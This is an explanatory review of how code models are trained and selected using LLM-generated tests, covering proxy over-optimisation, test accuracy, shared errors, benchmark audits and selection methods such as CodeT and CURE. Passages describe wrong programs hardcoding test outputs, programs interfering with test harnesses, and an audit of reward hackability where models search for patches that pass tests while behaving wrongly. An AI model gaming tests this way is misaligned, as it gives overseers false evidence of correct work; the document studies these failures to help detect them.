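# Over-optimisation against generated tests in preference learning for code

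## What is optimised when a code model learns from generated tests?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers train these models, and filter what they produce, largely by running the programs on tests. A test is an input paired with the output that a correct program should return, and programs that pass more tests count as better. Training requires tests for thousands of tasks, and writing good ones by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model write them as well. A *generated test* is one whose expected output came from a language model.

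The goal is *true correctness*, which means that the program does what the task specifies on every valid input. Nobody can run every valid input, so researchers can only estimate true correctness, usually with a larger or better set of tests. Training instead uses the results on one *test suite*, which is all the tests used to judge programs for a given task. Those results are a *proxy*, a measurable signal that developers optimise in place of the real goal. The proxy may be the *pass rate* (the share of the suite's tests that a program passes) or a stricter score that gives credit only for passing every test.

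The practice of treating programs that pass their tests as correct predates generated tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging programs by running them. Comparing their text with a reference solution works badly because very different programs can do the same job. They therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which are small tests of a single function. This convention is sensible, but it means that in much of the literature "correct" means only that a program passed the tests used in the experiment.

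### From a task to a training signal

The loop starts with a task in words. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, run a typical version of it. They gave programming instructions to GPT-4, which wrote a reference solution and some tests for each. They threw away any pair in which the solution failed its own tests, and between 42 and 64 per cent of pairs survived, depending on the source of the instructions. That left three to five tests per task on average. The model in training then wrote 20 programs for each task in their standard setting, and every program ran against the tests. (The filter catches disagreement between tests and solution. If GPT-4 misread the task the same way in both, the pair gets through.)

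The outcome is a pass/fail table with a row for each program and a column for each test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, who have the model in training write both the programs and the tests, put this in symbols. Let r(z, y) equal 1 if program y passes test z, and 0 if it fails. They imagine a perfect test z\* for each task, one that every correct program passes and every wrong program fails. What a developer wants to maximise is then the average of r(z\*, y) over the programs the model writes. But nobody has z\*. With m generated tests z₁ to zₘ, a developer who rewards the pass rate maximises the average of

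(r(z₁, y) + … + r(zₘ, y)) / m

and everything that can go wrong comes from the gap between those two quantities. Liu and colleagues say themselves that the available tests can be incomplete or even wrong.

Developers use the table in three main ways.

- Preference learning turns it into *preference pairs*, each made of two answers to one task, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
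- Reinforcement learning from test results turns each program's row into a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-reward programs become more likely. The adjusted model writes new programs, the same tests score them, and the cycle repeats.
- *Best-of-n* leaves the model alone: it samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other n − 1 go in the bin.

A close relative of best-of-n is *resampling*, which draws answers one after another until one passes the tests.

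The methods differ in how they use a row of test results. Zhang and colleagues label a program as chosen if it passes every test and rejected if it fails any, and they drop tasks with no chosen program from training. Liu and colleagues choose the program that passes the most tests. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), most reinforcement learning for code rewards only a full pass. On hard tasks, this can leave the model with nothing to learn from, because no program in the batch passes every test. Rewarding the pass rate gives partial credit, but it can also reward shortcuts, such as programs fitted to the particular test suite. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) assumes that generated tests contain errors and argues for rewards that tolerate them.

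### The median of a list

Finding the median of a list of numbers is a task small enough to check by hand. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Program A returns the median correctly. Program B does too, except that when the length is even it returns the lower of the two middle values. Suppose a language model has written three tests for this task.

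| Generated test | Right answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| median([3,1,2]) == 2 | 2 | pass | pass |
| median([5]) == 5 | 5 | pass | pass |
| median([1,2,3,4]) == 2 | 2.5 | fail | pass |
| Tests passed | | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first two tests are valid but weak. Both use lists of odd length, on which A and B always agree, so neither test can distinguish the programs. The third test is wrong. B passes all three tests and A passes two, so the preference pair has B as chosen and A as rejected, the reverse of what it should be. B is a *false positive*, a wrong program that the tests accept, and A is a *false negative*, a correct program that the tests reject. Best-of-n would keep B. Resampling would discard every copy of A until it produced a B.

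Now correct the third test to median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5. A passes 3 of 3, B passes 2 of 3, and the label is right.

Two other repairs leave A and B tied. Deleting the wrong test gives each program 2 of 2, so neither is preferred. Keeping it and adding a correct even-length test, such as median([6,5]) == 5.5, gives each 3 of 4. A second correct even-length test would put A ahead on pass rate. But if the rule requires a program to pass every test, A will fail as long as the wrong test stays in the suite, however many correct tests are added.

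People make such mistakes too. Task 47 of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python tasks, is to compute the median. Its description in the dataset that OpenAI published gives 15.0 as the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20], but the right answer is 8.0, which is what the task's own test expects. A language model that copied its expected output from the description would produce a wrong test. One precaution is to compute the expected output by running code, though that code has to be right. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) includes a prompt that demonstrates this for the median of an even-length list, with short snippets that sort [1, 3, 2, 5], average the two middle values and print 2.5. That test would catch B.

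It also matters whether a wrong verdict recurs. A *random error* is a wrong verdict whose probability doesn't depend on any feature of the program other than its correctness. For example, an overloaded machine might cut off one run in fifty, whatever it is running. A *systematic error* is tied to some feature of the task or program. If the test writer takes the lower middle value whenever a list has even length, programs like B win on every such task, and a model in training may learn to write them.

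### Goodhart's law and three outcomes

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using written answers and learned scoring models instead of programs and tests. A large scoring model stood in for the true goal, and smaller models trained to imitate it served as proxies. As the researchers optimised further against a proxy, the large model's score rose and then fell. *Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving.

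To say how far optimisation has gone, Gao and colleagues use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a trained or selected distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n they compute it from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 at n = 1, about 0.2 at n = 2 and about 2.0 at n = 20. (Where many programs tie, as they will on three tests, the real distance is smaller.)

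The median task is enough to produce the same rise and fall. A third program, C, mistakenly skips the sorting step and returns the middle element of the list, or the later of the two middle elements if the length is even. In this invented example, a model writes A 30 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 50 per cent. Best-of-n then picks the program with the highest pass rate, breaking ties at random. The table gives the percentage of picks that are correct, with their average pass rate in brackets.

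| Programs sampled (n) | The two weak tests only | With the wrong third test | With the third test corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% (75%) | 30% (57%) | 30% (60%) |
| 2 | 45% (88%) | 39% (70%) | 51% (75%) |
| 4 | 56% (97%) | 35% (84%) | 76% (90%) |
| 20 | 60% (100%) | 1% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The pass rate climbs to roughly 100 per cent in every column, so a developer watching only that rate could not tell the columns apart. True correctness can follow one of three patterns.

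Correctness can keep rising even while the proxy is inflated. With the two weak tests and n = 4, the pass rate is 97 per cent but only 56 per cent of the picks are correct. The optimisation is still useful, because 56 per cent is far better than the 30 per cent baseline.

True correctness can stall. Here it never exceeds 60 per cent, however many programs one samples, because the weak tests remove C but score A and B equally.

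More selection can also lower the chance of ending with A. When the suite contains the wrong test, a little selection helps because this suite also removes C. But as selection increases, the sample becomes more likely to contain a B, which beats A whenever both appear. The chance of ending with A is 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, the chance of drawing no B minus the chance of drawing only C. It peaks at n = 2 and then falls towards zero.

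Only the last two outcomes are over-optimisation. A gap between pass rate and correctness, even a large one, is not by itself evidence that a developer should have stopped earlier. To tell the outcomes apart, the developer needs *held-out tests*, which are used only to check programs, not to choose or reward them. In this example, the single held-out test median([6,5]) == 5.5 would be enough, because every B that passes the suite fails it.

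### HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions

Experiments on real models mostly use existing task sets. HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python tasks. Each consists of the start of a function, a short description and, on average, 7.7 tests. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test for its task, averaged over tasks. For k = 1, this is the share of sampled programs that pass every test.

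MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is a set of 974 short Python tasks that Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Crowdworkers wrote a description, a solution and three tests for each task. Three tests check little of a program's behaviour. Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, but none of its tests uses a string containing that character more than twice. Every solution from the best model deleted all the occurrences and still passed. Like Program B, these solutions are wrong but pass their tests, even though people wrote the tests.

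*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval that raises the average number of tests per task from under ten to 764. ChatGPT supplied about 30 starting inputs per task, and an automatic procedure made about a thousand more by altering them, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The researchers rewrote and checked the reference solutions, some of which had been faulty, and ran them on each input to get the expected outputs. These tests differ from the generated tests in the training loop because a language model helped produce the inputs but did not guess the expected outputs.

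MBPP+ does the same for MBPP, with 35 times as many tests according to the EvalPlus project, which maintains both extended sets. The notes to the EvalPlus leaderboard explain that MBPP+ draws on hand-verified tasks to exclude those with wrong tests. Even so, the maintainers later removed 21 broken tasks, leaving 378, and they have corrected reference solutions in both sets several times. Scores on the extended sets estimate true correctness better than scores on the originals do, but still imperfectly.

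### Wrong programs and interference with the tests

All the wrong programs so far pass the tests as written, some of them very crudely. Austin and colleagues included the three tests in their model's instructions. For a task about Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), the model once wrote a function that returned true for 383, the only positive example in the tests, and false for everything else. That program is useless, but it did run on the test inputs and return the expected outputs.

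Interference is a different failure, in which a program alters the tests, the code that runs them or the result they report. A pass then gives no information even about how the program handles the inputs in the suite. Developers can defend against this by isolating programs from the testing system. Chen and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, though they did so to protect the host computer from untrusted code. Isolation does not stop Program B, which accesses only the list it receives and returns the 2 that the faulty test requires.

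## How often are generated tests wrong, and how often do wrong programs pass?

In the median example, Program B beat the correct Program A because one test had a wrong expected output and the two valid tests were too weak to expose B's fault. Researchers measure these two defects separately, and a suite can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### From one test to a whole suite

Researchers usually judge a generated test by running it on a *reference solution*, a program they take to be correct. The *test accuracy* is the share of tests that the reference solution passes. Strength is harder to measure, because it depends on which wrong programs the tests are run on. Researchers usually collect a set of wrong programs and measure the share that the test suite rejects.

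If the rule is that a program must pass every test, one wrong test rejects every correct program, and any program that still passes is a false positive. If each test independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, a suite of five has no wrong tests 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and a suite of ten only 11 per cent. Weak tests never reject a correct program, but they let wrong ones through. Under this rule, adding more tests of the same quality therefore rejects more wrong programs but also more correct ones.

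Wrong tests do less harm when programs are scored by pass rate. A wrong test that no program passes counts equally against every program, so their order stays the same. Wrong tests do harm when some wrong program passes them, as with `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2`, because each one raises that program's score relative to those of correct programs.

### Test accuracy from 2022 to 2026

In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called a generated test "toxic" if at least one generated program passes it and the reference solution fails it. They had five models write both programs and tests for HumanEval, after deleting the worked examples from the task descriptions so that the models could not copy them. The strongest model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, produced about 391 usable tests per task. The researchers published accuracy and toxicity only as distributions over tasks, without averages, but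 the three OpenAI models wrote more accurate tests and fewer toxic ones than the two open models, InCoder and CodeGen. The toxicity rate also depends on how many programs are sampled, because each extra program might pass a wrong test that the others failed.

In one of their cases, the task is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Some generated programs wrongly counted a number equal to the threshold as below it. Those programs passed 226 of the generated tests, while the correct programs passed 218, so ranking the programs by number of passes would have put a wrong one first.

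Code coverage, a common measure of test quality, does not detect wrong expected outputs. It records which parts of a program the tests run, and a test runs the same lines whether its expected output is right or wrong. The tests from code-davinci-002 ran 95.7 per cent of the statements in the reference solutions, and InCoder's much less accurate tests ran 94.0 per cent.

Those models are long obsolete. The fullest figures for 2025 come from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. A generated test gets a positive reward if every correct program passes it, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs that fail it. CURE uses trusted tests that come with each training task to tell correct programs from wrong ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent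 before and after training for three models from Alibaba's Qwen series.

| Model | LiveBench | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.5 → 54.8 | 35.8 → 79.4 | 28.6 → 57.7 | 26.7 → 62.6 | 18.9 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.8 → 73.3 | 72.8 → 91.6 | 35.7 → 81.4 | 43.8 → 86.0 | 20.7 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.8 → 84.6 | 76.5 → 83.3 | 50.9 → 86.8 | 43.6 → 72.2 | 54.1 → 65.8 |

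Before training, most of the generated tests were wrong on almost every benchmark except MBPP, which has short tasks. Bad formatting explains little of this, since it affected only 9 per cent of the 7B model's tests and 1 per cent of the 14B model's. Training improved accuracy a great deal, but even at the 82.3 per cent reached on CodeForces, only 38 per cent of five-test suites would be free of errors if the errors were independent.

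Accuracy also doesn't measure how well tests catch wrong programs, and a model can raise it by testing only easy inputs. Wang and colleagues checked for this by training the 14B model with a simpler reward, given for any test that all the correct programs passed. Wrong programs then passed 42.2 per cent of the correct tests and 14.7 per cent of the wrong tests, compared with 36.5 and 9.1 per cent under the full reward.

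The 2026 figures vary widely with the kind of task. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write up to three tests per competition problem. The models were a lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and a Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode switched off. The researchers checked the tests' expected outputs against a panel of programs that contest judges had accepted, rather than a single reference solution, and scored an output only where the whole panel agreed. On 114 problems with three accepted programs each, the models' expected outputs matched the panel 27.8 and 50.1 per cent of the time, respectively. On a separate development set, the figures were 44.2 and 58.9 per cent.

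Whole suites did far worse than individual tests, with the panel confirming every test in a suite in only 2.5 and 5.1 per cent of the two models' attempts on the 114 problems. A suite also failed if it contained an input on which the panel disagreed. Liang and colleagues conclude that the better model's error rate "remains too high for use as a reward oracle". That is fair for these two models, but neither is close to the strongest of 2026.

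Larger models do better at testing functions that already exist, which is probably an easier job. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 generated tests from several models and strategies, and 72.1 per cent of them compiled, ran and made a real check. Among the failures, 1,073 tests were weak because they contained only a vacuous assertion, and 623 had a wrong expected output. The overall failure rate was 13.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-3.6-flash. These figures also count tests that did not compile, which are easy to detect, so they are not rates of wrong expected outputs.

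### When tests and programs share an error

CodeT assumed that a model's tests and programs are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree with one another, which would make it rare for a wrong program to match a wrong test. The threshold case suggests such matches are more common, because the model has to decide what "below" means at the boundary when it writes the program and again when it writes the test, and it can get this wrong both times.

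In *shared error*, the test and the program are wrong in the same way, so the program passes. This can happen when a model misreads the task in the same way while writing both, or when the test writer is shown a faulty program and copies its behaviour into the expected outputs.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how showing a model the code affects the tests it writes. They asked eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to write tests for 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS (a larger set of Python problems). Three prompts contained the task description, either alone, with correct code or with incorrect code. Two others contained only code. The incorrect code came from the models' real failures on the same tasks.

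With the description alone, about 72 per cent of the tests were right on average over the three datasets. Adding correct code raised this only slightly, to 73.9 per cent, but adding incorrect code lowered it by about a third, to 47.1 per cent. A developer who isn't sure the code is correct does better to leave it out of the prompt, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

To test whether the models were copying faults, the researchers also ran the generated tests on the incorrect code, using the prompts without a description. Lower accuracy alone could not show copying, because a model might write wrong tests that fit no program. Tests written from correct code passed on the incorrect program 26.3 per cent of the time, and tests written from that incorrect program passed on it 34.8 per cent of the time. Not every pass is a copied fault, because a valid but weak test would pass too. The gap was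 wider for whole suites. Averaged over the datasets, the incorrect program passed the entire suite about 17 per cent of the time when the tests were written from correct code, and about 30 per cent when they were written from the incorrect code. For GPT-4 on APPS, the figure rose from 12.8 to 51.7 per cent.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews an experiment in which tests generated from faulty code also detected fewer faults, about 14 per cent compared with 25 per cent for other tests. According to the same paper, this goes unnoticed because developers often judge generated tests by whether they pass on the current code and cover it, and a test that treats a fault as correct behaviour does both.

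Huang and colleagues found that incorrect code misled models less when they had written it themselves. Replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered test accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that self-testing is the most dangerous arrangement because models find their own mistakes plausible.

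This result does not overturn that explanation. The comparison needed tasks for which a model had written both a correct and an incorrect program, so it excluded tasks that the model misreads every time, where shared error should be worst. The experiment also measures the extra harm from seeing the code, not the harm from a misreading the model would make anyway. And the halving is less solid than it looks. Counting only suites with no wrong test, the gap shrinks from about 20 points to 15, and for GPT-4 on HumanEval, its own code did more damage than other code. Across the eleven models, Huang and colleagues also saw no strong link between how well a model solved MBPP tasks and how easily incorrect code misled it.

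Their data also suggest that errors are not independent, even when the prompt contains no code. Working from HumanEval descriptions alone, GPT-4 got 82.3 per cent of its tests right, and 62.4 per cent of its suites had no wrong test. If errors were independent at that rate, at most 56 per cent of suites with three or more tests would have no wrong test. The errors seem to cluster on particular tasks, which leaves fewer errors in the other tasks but makes it less likely that a few extra tests will outvote a mistake. Of the wrong tests, 99.3 per cent had a valid input and a wrong expected output.

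### What audits find in suites already in use

HumanEval+ gives a measure of how often wrong programs pass human-written tests. Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval's tests 80-fold and scored 26 models on both versions. GPT-4's score, with one program per task, fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent. Its programs passed the original tests on 145 of the 164 tasks, but the larger suite rejected 20 of those programs, about one in seven. Across all the models, the relative drop reached 19.3 per cent for pass@1 and 28.9 per cent for pass@100.

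For training, the unevenness of the drop matters more than its size. ChatGPT fell from 73.2 to 63.4 per cent, while Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell from 71.3 to 67.1 and overtook it. The weak tests had inflated each model's score by an amount that depended on what sort of mistakes it made, so they had also distorted the ranking.

Larger software tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with a reference patch (the code change that fixed the bug) and tests that check the fix. R2E-Gym offers similar tasks for training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites an audit of both sets but gives rates from an earlier version. The November 2026 version of the audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), revises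 those rates.

Rajan had models search for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4 per cent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. In R2E-Gym, they were found for between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks. A patch that behaves differently may still be a valid fix, so Rajan also gives a stricter count that includes only differences on an input described in the bug report. This lowers the SWE-bench rates to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent.

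The first version of the audit flagged 14 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4, a rate of 28.6 per cent. Rajan then compared each patch with the reference and removed three of the tasks, because the patches flagged as wrong were the correct fix. The samples are also small, and the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

These rates describe what the tests permit when something is searching for gaps in them. Rajan also reports how often wrong patches pass in ordinary use. He checked 873 patches from a public training set of patches that a coding agent wrote and that passed the tests. Of these, 19.4 per cent gave a different result from the reference on an input described in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. In a second set, built on R2E-Gym, the reviewer's figure was 5.4 per cent. No person labelled any of these cases. A second model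 reviewer flagged more patches in the first set, where the estimate is 6.4 per cent if both reviewers must object and 10.5 per cent if one objection is enough. For training, a rate of roughly one wrong fix in fifteen accepted patches is more relevant than 57.8 per cent, at least until the model being trained starts to search for gaps itself.

Rajan had a model write the missing tests and ran each one on the reference patch, which is known to be correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected the patch. The few that were inspected closely contained ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path, and an assertion that stated the opposite of the documented behaviour. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, a benchmark in which only 9.21 per cent of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

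Gupta and Joshi conclude from such results that the direction of the error depends on who writes the tests. Tests written by people mostly err by accepting wrong programs, whereas tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct ones. For code, the claim about models rests largely on Rajan's figure of 61.9 per cent, which describes tests that a model wrote specifically to make a given patch fail. The conclusion also needs qualifying when programs are compared by pass rate, because tests that reject correct programs can affect the comparison in different ways. A test with a broken import rejects every program and favours none, whereas the toxic tests in CodeT reject correct programs and favour particular wrong ones. An accuracy figure counts both kinds as wrong tests.

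Human-written test suites can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them reject correct solutions.

### Why an extended suite is still an estimate

All of these measurements compare a test suite with a better but still imperfect standard of correctness: a reference solution, a panel of accepted programs or a larger suite.

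The reference solutions used to judge generated tests can themselves be wrong. While building HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11 per cent of the tasks. Ten were logic errors, five were unhandled edge cases and three made the program too slow. In a task about checking dates, a missing pair of brackets made the reference solution reject 31 December 1999. Any study that used this solution would have counted a generated test as wrong if it correctly treated this date as valid. CodeT, published before the corrections, judged its tests by the original solutions.

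A task description may not specify the correct output or which inputs a program has to handle. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit input conditions by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks to exclude illegal inputs. Without that precaution, faulty tests can make a test set seem better at catching wrong programs than it is. Liang and colleagues made extra tests by altering the inputs and taking the expected output from a single accepted program. On the 114 competition problems, the share of wrong programs that the tests caught seemed to rise by 11.6 and 12.6 points for the two models. After they removed every test on which the other accepted programs disagreed, about 2 points of each gain remained.

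Agreement within the panel is better evidence than one program's answer, but accepted programs can share a fault, and disagreement does not prove that an input is invalid. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. Both agreed that the input was invalid in 94.4 per cent of cases and valid in 3.6 per cent, after the results were weighted for how the sample was drawn.

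An extended test suite still misses faults on inputs that nobody thought to include, and it also rejects some correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of MBPP in which only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

Two audits of DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of software tasks, gave very different estimates of how many passing patches are wrong. TestJack, which writes new tests for requirements that a passing patch may violate, rejects 43.5 per cent of passing runs. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong. Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches as wrong, or 0.9 per cent, and describes this figure as a lower bound. The two audits covered different models and runs.

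## When does passing more tests pick out the correct program?

A test suite doesn't have to be as reliable for choosing between programs as for judging a single program. If a developer samples 16 programs from a model and keeps the one that passes the most tests, the correct program can fail some tests and still be chosen, as long as it passes more than each of the others. The developer does not train the model in this setting.

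### One correct program against one wrong one

Wang and colleagues worked out when the count of passed tests is a reliable guide, as the basis for their training method CURE. They compare one correct program with one wrong program on m generated tests, using three probabilities:

- pᵤ is the chance that a generated test is right.
- p₀₁ is the chance that the wrong program passes a right test.
- p₀₀ is the chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

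They assume that the correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. It therefore gains a point on its rival when a test is right and the rival fails it, which has probability pᵤ(1 − p₀₁). It loses a point when a test is wrong and the rival passes it, which has probability (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀. On any other test the two programs either both pass or both fail. The average gain per test is

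μ = pᵤ(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀

and after m tests the correct program leads by roughly μm points. If μ is above zero, the chance that it ranks ahead approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. If μ is below zero, that chance approaches 0, and if μ is exactly zero it approaches one half. So more tests make the ranking reliable if and only if μ is positive. For positive μ, Wang and colleagues also prove that the correct program ranks ahead with probability at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8).

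μ equals the correct program's average pass rate, pᵤ, minus the wrong program's average pass rate. The table shows three invented cases, with a tie counted as a failure.

| Case (pᵤ, p₀₁, p₀₀) | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | μ | Correct one ahead after 10 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate tests (0.7, 0.4, 0.5) | 70% | 43% | 0.27 | 84% | over 99% |
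| Mostly wrong tests (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 40% | 54% | −0.14 | 18% | under 2% |
| Shared misreading (0.7, 0.8, 0.9) | 70% | 83% | −0.13 | 18% | under 2% |

The bound greatly overestimates how many tests are needed. With μ = 0.27, it requires 329 tests to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of ranking the correct program first, but about 22 are enough in practice.

Two assumptions matter here. The first is that correct programs fail every wrong test, which is true only if each input has a single right output. The second is that the tests are independent draws. Test errors tend to cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-4's results on HumanEval suggested, so pᵤ has to be the value for the individual task rather than an average across tasks. An average of 0.7 could come from a pᵤ of 0.95 on 70% of tasks and about 0.1 on the other 30%, where more tests could well make the ranking worse.

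### How bad can the tests be?

Rearranging the formula shows that μ is positive when pᵤ, the test accuracy, is greater than p₀₀ / (1 − p₀₁ + p₀₀). This threshold depends heavily on p₀₀, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) measured the same quantities for CodeGen, an early open model, on HumanEval, and settled on typical values of 0.3 for pᵤ, 0.4 for p₀₁ and 0.1 for p₀₀. These values make μ about 0.11, so counting passes should work even though 70 per cent of the tests are wrong. With the same p₀₁ and p₀₀, μ is positive as long as more than about 14 per cent of the tests are right.

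Across five models, p₀₀ was close to zero on most tasks, while p₀₁ took almost any value. The low p₀₀ makes sense, because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if it makes the matching mistake. For the program in the last row of the table, which does make the matching mistake, the required accuracy is 82 per cent.

Results from selecting among real programs are consistent with this. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, had Qwen2.5-7B write 16 programs and 16 tests for each of 1,345 competition-style problems. Only 14.6 per cent of the tests were correct, even lower than Wang and colleagues found for the same model. Choosing the program that passed the most tests, instead of picking one at random, raised accuracy from 19.0 to 22.1 per cent. With the 14B model, 32.4 per cent of the tests were correct, and the same method raised accuracy from 23.9 to 33.2 per cent.

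In those two results, both the tests and the programs were better, so their effects can't be separated. Hu and colleagues also kept the 7B model's programs and changed only the test writer. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2's tests, 41.0 per cent of which were right, they picked a correct program for 30.1 per cent of problems. After they used their own procedure to revise the 7B model's tests repeatedly, 78.3 per cent of the revised tests were right, but they picked a correct program for only 31.3 per cent of problems. This must be partly because no test can pick out a correct program when none of the 16 is correct. Every test writer they tried did at least as well as a random pick on all four benchmarks, but these are averages, and μ could still be negative on individual tasks.

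### One correct program against many wrong ones

A developer who samples 100 programs needs the correct one to pass more tests than every wrong one. This can fail in two ways, and adding tests prevents only one of them.

A wrong program can match or beat the correct one by luck. If 7 out of 10 of the fairly accurate tests in the table are right, a given wrong program has about an 8 per cent chance of doing so. With 20 wrong programs that behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is 81 per cent. More generally, Chen, Hong and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of tests, the accuracy of picking the program with the most passes falls to zero as wrong programs accumulate. Accuracy also declines in their simulation, which uses 30 tests per task. But a wrong program's chance of getting lucky shrinks exponentially as tests are added, so a modest number of extra tests makes up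 for a large number of extra programs.

The other is the shared misreading in the last row of the table, where more tests make things worse. Suppose that one wrong program in 20 misreads the task in the same way as the test writer, and the other 19 behave as in the first row. A sample of 20 wrong programs then has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one that misreads the task, and a sample of 100 has a 99 per cent chance. If the sample includes one, 100 tests will almost always rank it above the correct program. Yet anyone who measured only the averages over all the wrong programs would expect the ranking to work, because p₀₁ is 0.42, p₀₀ is 0.52 and μ is 0.25, almost as good as 0.27.

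This conclusion follows from Wang and colleagues' proof, though they do not draw it. The proof holds the two programs fixed, so each wrong program has its own μ. The average μ is a fair guide for a small sample, which will mostly contain typical wrong programs. But a large search will also find atypical ones, and a single program with a negative μ is enough for a wrong program to beat the correct one.

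### Letting the programs vote as well

Chen and colleagues designed CodeT to help in such cases by using agreement among the programs as further evidence. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, then returns any program from the highest-scoring group.

In the threshold task from the previous section, the 30 programs that got the boundary wrong passed 226 tests, while the 61 correct programs passed 218. CodeT scores the two groups as 30 × 226 = 6,780 and 61 × 218 = 13,298, so it picks a correct program, whereas counting passes alone would not.

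CodeT relies on correct programs behaving alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. In the median example, 100 typical samples contain 30 copies of A (correct), 20 of B (which returns the lower middle value) and 50 of C (which skips the sort). On the suite with the wrong third test, A passes two tests, B three and C one. Multiplying copies by tests passed gives scores of 60, 60 and 50. B would win on tests passed alone, but CodeT ties it with A, and A would win if the model wrote it slightly more often.

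*B4* proves the general condition, which compares groups of programs that pass the same tests. The comparison uses each group's share of the sampled programs multiplied by the number of tests it passes. For a fixed set of tests, CodeT's chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows if the correct programs have the largest product, and to one if an incorrect group does. Sampling more programs therefore helps CodeT on some tasks and makes an error more likely on others.

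Shared error is damaging because it raises both factors: many programs contain the same misreading, and many tests accept it. One HumanEval task asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the sum of its "first index value, last index value" is odd, and in descending order if the sum is even. The intended sum includes only those two values. In the case that Chen and colleagues describe, a group of four programs that summed the entire list outranked a group of three that correctly summed only the first and last values.

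With the same model, OpenAI's code-cushman-001, CodeT failed to put a correct program in the top group on 53 of the 164 tasks even though the model had generated one. Chen and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and attributed about a fifth to ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

CodeT still did much better than a random pick. On HumanEval, it raised the accuracy of the strongest model, code-davinci-002, from 47.0 to 65.8 per cent. Choosing the largest group of programs with matching outputs, without using expected outputs, reached 55.1 per cent, so the generated tests helped beyond agreement alone. On CodeContests, where correct programs were rare, accuracy rose only from 0.7 to 2.1 per cent.

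Having a different model write the tests also helped. CodeGen's accuracy under CodeT was 36.7 per cent with its own tests and 47.7 per cent with tests from code-davinci-002. That may be because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes or because its mistakes are less like CodeGen's, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

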